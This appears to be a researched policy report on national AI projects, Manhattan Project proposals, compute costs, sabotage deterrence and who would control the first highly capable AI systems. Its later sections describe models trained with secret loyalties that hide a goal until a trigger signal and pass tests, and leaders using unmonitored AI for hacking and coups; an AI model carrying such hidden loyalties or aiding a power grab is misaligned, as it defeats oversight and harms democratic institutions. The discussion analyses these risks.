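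France still depends partly on foreign companies. The ministry chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, and the French firm Orange for its classified AI supercomputer. Mistral, the best-known symbol of European independence in AI, is planning a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with France's public investment bank, Nvidia and MGX, and the project relies on American chips and Emirati money.

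### South Korea's contest

In June 2025, South Korea launched a competition to build a national AI model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's best. News reports put the initial budget at about 530 billion won. The government chose five teams and planned to drop the weakest in stages until two were left, while lending chips and giving data to those still competing. Japan's earlier Fifth Generation programme had instead pooled its researchers in one institute.

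The main rule was that each team had to train its model from scratch. Naver Cloud, a favourite, was eliminated in January 2026 because it had built on existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. NC AI was also eliminated. The government then offered an extra place, but neither company wanted it. One start-up official complained that organising the required consortium was itself a heavy burden (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026)). The start-up Motif eventually took the place.

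The second evaluation, in August, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for users' opinion. The government eliminated Motif, although its model scored the highest of four firms' models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent measure that combines several tests. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31. Motif ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

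The scoring explains how this could happen. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert opinion and 5 on users' opinion, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Motif could have won the benchmarks by the full 4 points and still lost up to 7.4 on the other two parts. Officials said that its model was less usable and less widely applicable. Those criteria make sense for a model meant for factories and ministries, but they are a poor way to find the team most likely to reach the frontier.

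By late September, the Korean government doubted the design of its national AI model contest. The science minister had described the evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards", and his ministry was reportedly considering a special company to build a frontier model (Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. A separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) is to start a month later. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes a professor who asks why anyone would use the contest's model if the frontier programme succeeds.

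Computing power is the bigger obstacle. The government planned to supply about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026. Running at 40 percent of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would take about four months to repeat the training of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Even if each of the three teams got 1,000 chips, they would have 3,000 in total, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 in early 2025. The new programme's budget is half what Colossus cost.

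### Who holds which rights

| Control right | DeepSeek in China | Stargate UAE | Mistral and the French army | South Korea's contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Founder and private investors, with state funds since 2026 | G42 and its partners | Investors for the models, the ministry for its use | Companies, with chips and data from the state |
| Who owns weights and patents | DeepSeek, which publishes its weights | OpenAI | Mistral | The companies |
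| Who hosts | DeepSeek, or anyone with a copy | G42's site, which OpenAI and Oracle operate | French infrastructure | The companies |
| Who may use it, and for what | Almost anyone, for almost anything | OpenAI's customers, within US export rules | Armed forces and some public bodies | Companies and public agencies |
| Who decides on release | DeepSeek, with official approval for public services in China | OpenAI | Mistral | The companies |
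| Who may inspect | Regulators, for public services | US officials, for the chips | The ministry, for what it buys | The ministry, at each evaluation |

None of these governments owns the weights of a leading model. The UAE has paid the most but has the fewest rights over the models. France has spent very little and obtained the right to run a model domestically, which is the most important right for an army.

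### Could any of them do it alone?

China already builds models close to American ones without help from American AI firms. Its weak point is hardware. A Chinese lab would show that it no longer needs Nvidia if it trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips and published enough detail for outsiders to check the cost. Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is much easier and is weaker evidence of independence from Nvidia.

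The other states are unlikely to build a frontier system individually in the next few years without American or Chinese firms. The UAE has the money and the power supply but needs Washington's approval for every large shipment of chips. K2 Think, one of its best-publicised models of 2025, started from weights that Alibaba had published. France has a developer that trains its own models, but it has far less computing power than the American leaders. South Korea looks the most promising in the long run because its companies make most of the world's advanced memory for AI chips and it has several chip designers. Its contest still relies on Nvidia's processors, however.

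A complete training record, beginning with random weights and including the sources of the data, would be better evidence that a country can build frontier models independently than a high benchmark score, because a team can get much of its model's ability by distilling a stronger one. Upstage opened its records to outside experts in January 2026 after someone accused it of copying a Chinese model. The model would also have to do nearly as well as the leading models on new tests that its developers had never seen, and the next version would have to keep up a year later. The country would also need chips it could replace if the United States stopped selling them. Motif's tenth place partly meets the performance condition, but no model from the UAE, France or South Korea has yet met all of these conditions.

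## Could one government-led project build the most capable AI?

A single national project would combine a country's frontier AI development in one government-led effort. No country had announced one by December 2026. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government calls the Genesis Mission its flagship programme and says 15 federal agencies are part of it. But the mission applies AI to science and leaves companies to build their own frontier models. Several writers and one official commission have proposed something much bigger, usually with the atomic bomb project in mind.

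### Four proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea famous in June 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at all intellectual work. He expected a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI firms, to change minds in Washington. The firms would then merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies might work as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon, or enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, so their staff would not necessarily become public employees.

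Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a prediction. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to him, accepts that AI may soon automate all intellectual work and matter greatly in war, but doubts that the state will therefore take over. Electricity, aircraft and the Internet also mattered to armies, and private firms still run most of those industries. A commenter on the reply objected that none of them had a bottleneck like uranium enrichment, while frontier AI depends on a few huge computing clusters. That is a good reason to think a state could take control of AI development, but not to think it would do the work better.

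In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress on China, approved the report, and this was its first recommendation. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so a chip factory would have to fill the project's orders before those for most weapons. Both measures would keep the companies as contractors, which is less radical than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. The recommendation included no budget.

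Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes a public-private partnership that would include America's allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and those who pay more get more of the technology and the work. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current generation, and use them for a pilot training run. If the run went well, the partners would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by having chipmakers sell their best chips only to the partnership.

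The fourth plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), leaves out both the United States and China. It is meant for countries that have good researchers and some computers but could not reach the frontier alone. It proposes a few shared sites, run by managers who can decide quickly, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive licences to the models in return.

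| Plan | Members | Who would decide | Who would pay | What companies would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | United States, then other democracies | US government | Mostly Congress | Merge |
| The commission | United States | US government | Congress | Work under long contracts |
| Belfield | United States and allies | US government, after consulting the others | Governments, companies and investors | Build the clusters, then join |
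| Abecassis and colleagues | Countries other than the United States and China | Appointed managers, under the members' oversight | Members | Adapt the joint models |

The middle powers' plan would cost less than it sounds, but probably more than its advocates think. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware of the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. They start from $3 billion in 2025, for the computers behind xAI's Grok 3 model, and assume the cost grows 1.9-fold a year. Starting instead from the $7 billion that Pilz and colleagues estimated for xAI's whole Colossus system in March 2025, the same growth rate would give about $48 billion. Rich countries could share that sum, but a developer has to build a new cluster every year or two.

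Abecassis and colleagues are also generous in estimating the available talent. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who moved to California long ago and may not want to return. A bigger problem is that the partnership would need American chips, as they acknowledge, so the US government could stop it much as it can stop the data centres in the Gulf.

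### The bomb, the Moon and the vaccine

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project is only one of three precedents people commonly cite. The first two cost figures below come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
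|---|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly cost as a share of the US economy | 0.4% | 0.8%, for all of NASA | Under 0.1% |
| Contractors | Industrial firms built and ran the plants | Some 20,000 companies and universities | Drug companies developed and made the vaccines |
| Secrecy | Nearly total | Mostly public | Public programme, partly secret contracts |
| State's starting position | No private market, and few experts outside its reach | Already paid for nearly all rocket development | Companies had most of the staff, designs and factories |

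When the US Army took over atomic bomb development in 1942, nobody was selling bombs or enriched uranium. The Army could recruit most of the leading physicists from universities without buying out a profitable business. Companies still did much of the work. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it gave up any patents. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army with building the secret towns, guarding the sites and organising supplies. About 90 percent of the money went on plants and fissile material rather than designing the weapon.

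AI also needs expensive facilities, and most of the money goes to computing clusters. But companies already own these clusters and employ the people who know how to use them. A government starting from scratch would have to outbid those companies for both.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that a crash programme can greatly shorten the path to AGI only once researchers understand the problem well enough to have a clear plan. The atomic bomb's designers knew roughly how much fissile material they needed, while DARPA's computer vision researchers in the 1980s had money and deadlines but no method that worked. AI today falls somewhere in between. More computing power has produced better models for over a decade, but nobody knows how much more it would take to build a system that can do most intellectual work.

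Apollo had a clearer goal than AI development does. Its contractors also had no private customers for a lunar lander if they lost NASA's contract, but an AI firm that dislikes the terms of a national project can keep selling its models to businesses, unless the government forbids it or takes its chips.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is the closest match. In 2020, as with AI today, private firms had most of what the state needed, although government scientists had helped to design Moderna's vaccine. The programme left the firms separate, supported several vaccines at once and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Pfizer accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses but took no development money from the programme. Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December, seven months after the programme began, and Moderna's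 a week later. The programme's other vaccines came months later or never reached the American market.

The US government was almost the only American customer for the vaccines, so its orders strongly influenced what the companies did. AI companies, by contrast, expect private customers to pay for their computers. A large government order would therefore change less, except for things that private customers don't value enough, such as data centres that can withstand foreign spies.

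### The scale in money

The US economy was worth about $32 trillion in 2026. The table applies the historical shares to that figure and compares the results with the $725 billion that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest that year.

| | Share of the US economy | Amount in 2026 | Compared with the four firms' plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $128 billion | 18% |
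| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $256 billion | 35% |
| Both together | 1.2% | $384 billion | 53% |
| The four firms | 2.3% | $725 billion | 100% |

Apollo took a little over half of NASA's budget, so counting Apollo alone would put it close to the Manhattan Project. A government that paid for both programmes again in the same year would still spend about half as much as the four firms.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the firms' advantage. Their $725 billion also pays for data centres abroad and for servers that run search engines and online shops, and the firms use many of their AI chips to answer customers' questions rather than to train models. A national project could spend its whole $128 billion on one system. It could also exceed the historical shares of national income. The United States spent well over a third of its national income on defence at the height of the Second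 World War, and the bomb cost 0.4 percent because that was what the job required. A frightened Congress could find $725 billion, though the government would then be buying chips from the same few suppliers as the companies.

### How large a training run?

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and 500 times as many as Grok 3, whose training run was the largest they knew of at the time. They assumed the project would have all the money and political support it needed, and they did not predict or recommend such a project.

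The figure comes from two methods. The first assumes that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, which is NASA's peak share of GDP applied to GDP at the time of the analysis. Four-fifths of the money goes on hardware, and a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. All the chips then train one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, using 8-bit arithmetic, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. The second method projects Nvidia's sales to American customers and pools all those chips, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations.

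Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the government could direct most of it to one place. They expected the project to reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the country's chips would gain about one year even without extra money.

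Private spending has since overtaken Berg and Ho's budget. At $244 billion a year for three years, that budget comes to $732 billion, almost exactly what the four firms planned to invest in 2026 alone. The government has not started the project. If it began in January 2027, it would have one year left and would depend almost entirely on computers that companies had already installed or ordered. Berg and Ho also assumed that the government could requisition electricity under the Defense Production Act, but that power lapsed in 1953.

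A government project is now very unlikely to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. Engineers normally increase the size of training runs in stages and test their methods at each stage, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more work than expected even at a much smaller scale. Pooling chips would still give the project more computing power for one model than any single company has.

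### What a merger would gain and lose

Suppose four companies each own a million AI chips and use half of them to serve customers. Each company can put at most 500,000 chips into one training run. If they merged, they could put in two million, four times as many, without reducing service to customers. To use the other two million, the project would have to cut off the customers whose payments help buy next year's chips, and taxpayers would have to replace that income.

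Better security is the most common argument for a merger. A report by the consultancy Gladstone AI claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab (*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025)). Outsiders can hardly check this, since the published version is redacted, but other evidence suggests that security was weak. RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs. Stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth.

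At the top security levels, investigators would look into AI company employees' finances and foreign relatives, and staff would work in windowless rooms without their phones and might lose ordinary office software such as Slack. A company that adopted these rules alone would work more slowly and lose people to its competitors, but a government could impose them on every company at once. That is a strong case for common security rules, but such rules would not require the companies to merge.

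A merger would not guarantee secrecy either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949. The Soviets still had to build reactors and factories to make the bomb, whereas someone who stole a finished model's weights would need only enough computers to run them.

The greatest risk is probably failing to recruit and keep talented researchers. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and strict vetting would exclude some of them. Others hold shares in their employers worth far more than any public salary. The government could let a contractor run the site and pay market wages, as it does at Los Alamos, but it would struggle to match the potential gains from those shares. The war against Nazi Germany also motivated the physicists of the Manhattan Project. Without a comparable motive,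 AI researchers could resign and start new companies or move abroad.

Slow purchasing kept ChatGPT off the Pentagon's chatbot portal for months, but this problem is easier to solve. A project with the president's support could avoid most of the delays, as the Manhattan Project did with its top priority for scarce materials.

With only one project, a big mistake could also set back the whole effort, whereas a wrong choice at one of several competing firms leaves the others unharmed. Officials in South Korea and China have already failed to identify the strongest developers. The Manhattan Project dealt with the risk of a wrong choice by pursuing several ways to enrich uranium and more than one bomb design. When its scientists found in 1944 that their simpler design would not work with plutonium, a small team was already working on the alternative. An AI project could also keep competing teams,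 but it would have to divide its chips among them and lose part of the benefit of pooling.

The last claimed benefit of a single project is more time for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see ambiguous test results and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A merged project could wait without risking its lead to an American competitor, as a company would, though it would still have to worry about foreign ones. This helps if the project's leaders want to use the time, but the commission's programme would be "dedicated to racing", which would give its managers little reason to stop.

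Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria, in his own judgement. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first only on security. He thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely, partly because the government would need the companies' willing help.

A government-led project could probably build the most capable AI if the leading companies joined with most of their staff. The project would then be a merger of those companies, with government funding and security, and the reorganisation would slow it down at first. Without the companies' cooperation, the government might get the chips but would have too few people who knew how to use them well.

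### Would a rival sabotage it?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the rivals it was meant to beat. If China believed that an American project was about to produce a system that could disarm it, China would try to stop the project. It could bribe an employee to corrupt a training run, attack the cluster's power supply with malware or, in the extreme case, fire missiles at the data centre. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

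"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which each side holds back because it expects the other to wreck any attempt at dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make clear which projects they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody strikes by mistake.

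A huge desert campus is hard to hide and easy to hit, as the attacks on Amazon's data centres in the UAE suggest. But those attacks are poor evidence that China would attack American soil in peacetime and risk a nuclear response, because the UAE was already caught up in a war.

In a 2025 commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A nuclear attack is obvious and the response to it would be devastating. An AI project progresses gradually inside a building, so a rival may not know when to strike or whether a strike has worked. The owner can also spread the chips over many sites and keep copies of the weights elsewhere. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. A damaged AI project might likewise continue with more money and more secrecy.

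Defenders of the sabotage argument can reply that a rival only needs to delay the project until its own catches up. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges and probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by no more than a year or so. That is a modest delay for nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war once AI is powerful enough. If he is right, China has more reason to attack the project he describes.

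### Is the race worth winning?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop this into a general argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The usual reason to race is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the same assumption makes the race extremely dangerous, because a state that expects to lose everything has reason to attack first, and a state in a hurry has less time to make sure it can control its own system. They add that the winner's democracy might not survive such a concentration of power.

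Their argument depends on what each country would gain by racing while the other holds back. Invented scores from 1 to 5 for an outcome's value to the United States illustrate this.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

With these scores, the United States does best if neither country races. If China holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The United States should therefore hold back if *p* is above one half. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each country would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too.

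Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is one point better than holding back, whatever China does. The disagreement is about that number. People who think a lone American project could control its system and keep the peace will put it at 5. Katzke and Futerman think such a project could easily lose control of its system or start a war, which makes 3 or less more realistic.

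Supporters of a national project can reply that *p* is low, because neither government trusts the other and a secret project could break any agreement. Satellites can detect the buildings and power plants that large training runs need, which helps with verification. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so verifying an agreement would also require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside. Sceptics can also reject the starting assumption and argue that AI gives its owner only a gradual advantage. In that case, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason for a Manhattan Project.

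A project's design could change these odds. Belfield argues that China would fear a surprise attack less from an allied partnership, since the United States would have trouble persuading several governments and companies to secretly join an attack. The partners would also have to tell each other when a large training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this information with China. Aschenbrenner proposes offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. China would probably want more than a promise, because the country making it would be about to become far stronger than China.

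## Who would control the first highly capable systems?

A highly capable system can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, so whoever directs it gains large economic or military power. Outsiders would probably not know about the system at first. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but released it only in June. Those three months made little difference, but a similar delay could matter a great deal with a system that does its developer's research.

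### Why being first might matter

AI firms already use their models to build new ones. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model made its staff about four times as productive on average (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Both firms have reason to advertise such results. Research also doesn't speed up as much as staff productivity does, because experiments still need chips.

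If AI did all of this research, each new system could help design a better one sooner. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after full automation. About three years separated GPT-2, which often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, from ChatGPT.

Suppose a rival is four months behind when the leader automates its research. By the time the rival does the same, the leader could be three years' worth of progress ahead. The rival would then speed up too and stay only four months behind on the calendar, but during those months the two systems might differ as much as GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

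The leader could also run many copies of its system. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have chips capable of about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If each copy needed as much computation as a brain, the company could run between one million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). Even one million is far more than the number of researchers at any AI firm.

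With such a workforce, the leader might extend its lead by designing better chips, lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, or sabotaging their training runs. It would also have less reason to sell access to its best system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that firms may release less as their internal models become more valuable for competition, which would let power build up without outsiders noticing.

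### How long would a lead last?

Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, considers in *AGI and World Government* whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The note also describes a less dramatic possibility, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

So far, competitors have caught up with the leading developers. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, according to Davidson and colleagues. At that rate, matching a model that takes $1 billion of computing today would take about $110 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. They also cite data from Epoch AI, in which the most expensive models came from four developers between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty since.

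Rising costs will push some developers out, but may leave more than one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

The most recent rankings also show a close race. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis tied models from Anthropic and OpenAI for first place with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, is clearly weaker, but anyone can download it. Xiaomi said that the model had scored 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

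These scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would not show whether a firm had a far stronger internal model. They also come from a time when people still directed most AI research, so they are weak evidence about what happens once that research is fully automated.

A short lead still seems more likely than a lasting one, because rivals can automate their research too, and staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. Dominating other countries would probably take years, but a short lead may be enough for a coup, which can be over in a day.

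Governments could also limit the leading company's advantage. Forethought suggests requiring that company to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective computing behind its best one. Effective computing counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. These rules would limit the leader's advantage in effective computing to about tenfold. The policy would also spread dangerous abilities to more companies, and thieves could steal the weights from any of them.

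### Four arrangements

The table shows who would hold each of the six control rights under four arrangements. It also shows who could direct the system in secret, who could stop its use and who would find out. In the first arrangement, private firms sell to the government, as American firms do now. In the second, a government agency must also approve each release. In the third, the state and private investors jointly govern one company, and both must agree to major decisions. The fourth is a single national project.

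| | Firms with government customers | Firms under a release veto | Jointly governed company | Single national project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors and customers | Investors and customers | Both owners | Mostly taxpayers |
| Who owns the weights | Firm | Firm | The company | State, or a contractor for it |
| Who hosts | Firm or its cloud provider; sometimes the customer | The same | The company, perhaps on a guarded site | State |
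| Who may use it, and for what | Firm as it likes; customers under contract | The same, once officials approve release | As both owners agree | Government, and anyone it admits |
| Who decides on release | Firm | Firm and state together | Both owners | Government |
| Who may inspect | Customers, for what they buy | State, before release | Both owners | Government's own inspectors |
| Who could direct it in secret | Chief executive and a few staff | The same | Managers, if they deceive both owners | Project head or president |
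| Who could stop its use | Firm at once; the state slowly, by law | The same, but the state can also block release | Either owner | President; Congress, by cutting funds |
| Who would find out | Staff, then customers and rivals | Staff, then government testers | Staff and both owners' inspectors | Staff with clearance, and legislators if someone tells them |

The chief executive of the leading firm could order an internal system to train the next model to secretly obey him, whoever the customer is. Because the firm owns and hosts the system, he would need no outside permission, though a few engineers might notice. The military can test the copy it buys, but a model that acts on its hidden loyalty only after a particular signal could pass every test. The best outside check is that the military can buy from other firms and use their models to examine this one.

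A release veto gives officials a chance to catch the problem before the model reaches the military. It doesn't stop the executive from using the system inside the firm to plan a political campaign or hack a competitor. Officials can also seek favours in exchange for lifting a veto. Anthropic made several promises to the government while the June 2026 export order kept its models offline, and a less scrupulous official could have asked for secret access.

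Control of a jointly governed company depends on who works inside it. Government directors who only read a monthly report would learn little, and the US government's shares in Intel show that a state can own part of a company without any special right to information. If each owner has its own inspectors with access to the training runs, an executive has to deceive both owners to hide something. The weakness of joint governance is that either owner can block an urgent safety measure as easily as a dangerous project.

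In a national project, the project's head or the president might give a secret order. Staff would risk prison if they told a newspaper, and no other developer would have tools good enough to examine the project's models. A secret order would therefore be hardest to detect in a national project, and could be easiest to detect in a jointly governed company if it had independent inspectors. No public proposal for a state stake in an American frontier developer includes such inspectors.

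### Does one project concentrate power?

Hadshar and Davidson think a single Western AI project is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power in three ways. It would remove the competitors who have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell good AI services cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker systems. And it would work more closely with the government than several firms could, partly because there is only one president to deal with.

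Careful design could reduce these effects. Forethought describes a project that does only the first phase of training and the safety tests, then shares models close to its best with several companies, which adapt and sell them. Private firms share their models to avoid losing customers, but this project would share its models only as long as its rules required it. Hadshar and Davidson doubt anyone could enforce those rules once the project had become very powerful.

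They hold this view tentatively and call the overall question "very unclear". They could be wrong if only a central project can keep its model weights secure, if governments fail to regulate a race among several firms, or if China responds less strongly than they expect. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who puts it at 50 percent would worry more that each additional project adds another chance of building a system nobody can control.

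The best reply to their main argument is that several firms may be less independent than they look. One government can pressure all of them through contracts, export licences, permits and public threats. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI quickly made its own deal. If every developer depends on one president's goodwill, that president may gain much of the power of a national project without creating one.

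That reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic kept its limits, went to court and won some of its claims, and its staff and managers could speak publicly throughout. The head of a government project could be dismissed immediately for refusing the same order. Competition among firms is weak protection against a determined government, but it leaves people outside the government who can refuse and explain why.

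### When a leader no longer needs people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals had made it a public scandal. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check on leaders, and they describe three ways it could do so.

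Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to them personally. A head of state might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and engineers under wartime pressure might not specify how the robots should respond to an illegal order. Many human soldiers would hesitate at such an order, but a thousand robots running the same model would probably all obey or all refuse.

Leaders could also build a secret loyalty into AI systems. For example, an executive could have one generation of internal systems train the next to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to later ones, including some that run weapons or advise generals. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a signal appears, but that deception is basic. Putting a flexible, lasting loyalty into a leading model would currently take so much technical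 work that colleagues would probably notice, though the danger grows as AI replaces those colleagues.

The third way is exclusive access. A chief executive or president could demand a system without safeguards or monitoring and use it for hacking, propaganda and political strategy while everyone else had weaker tools. That leader could then attempt a coup without robot soldiers. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, because other units did not intervene. A leader with superior AI might hack military communications and persuade other units that the coup had already succeeded.

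Davidson and colleagues accept that all this assumes AI far more capable than the systems they knew in April 2025, and that established democracies rarely have coups. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They argue that coups are usually rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions, and that this protection would disappear if machines replaced the soldiers. A leader might also never plan a coup in advance. He could ask an unrestricted system how to achieve an ordinary political aim and find that seizing power was the easiest way.

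The argument is strongest for secret loyalties and exclusive access inside a developer, because neither requires the army to change first. It applies to both private firms and government projects. The number of developers still matters, because one firm's system can examine another's only if the two are roughly equal in capability.

### Wide shareholding and two vetoes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to keep AGI development in one or more companies whose shares people and governments anywhere can buy. The host government would regulate these companies and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the current situation is already fairly close to this, so his model is partly an argument against nationalisation.

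If rich and powerful people in many countries owned shares in an AI company, they would oppose its seizure to protect their investment. Rival states could share in the profits instead of racing or resorting to sabotage. The company could make a seizure harder by keeping some data centres abroad. It could also give each of several countries a cryptographic key and build the data centres to run only while enough of those countries regularly sent signed messages. If six of nine countries had to send them, any four could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs.

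Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American project. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same share and 1 means one person has everything, a project that only they owned would score about 0.96, even if they all had equal stakes. World share ownership probably scores 0.90 to 0.92. His arithmetic is right, but both scores indicate very unequal ownership, and an American without savings would have a vote in a national project but almost no voice in the company.

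Voting power in the company could be much less equal than share ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a special share, which founders might receive, has 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of all shares as special shares and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says voting power should ideally be spread widely too, but many technology founders already keep control through special shares and have little reason to give it up.

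The model's most attractive feature is what Bostrom calls "a kind of dual veto". The company can refuse to build what the government wants, and the government can forbid what the company wants. A national project would need only the government's consent.

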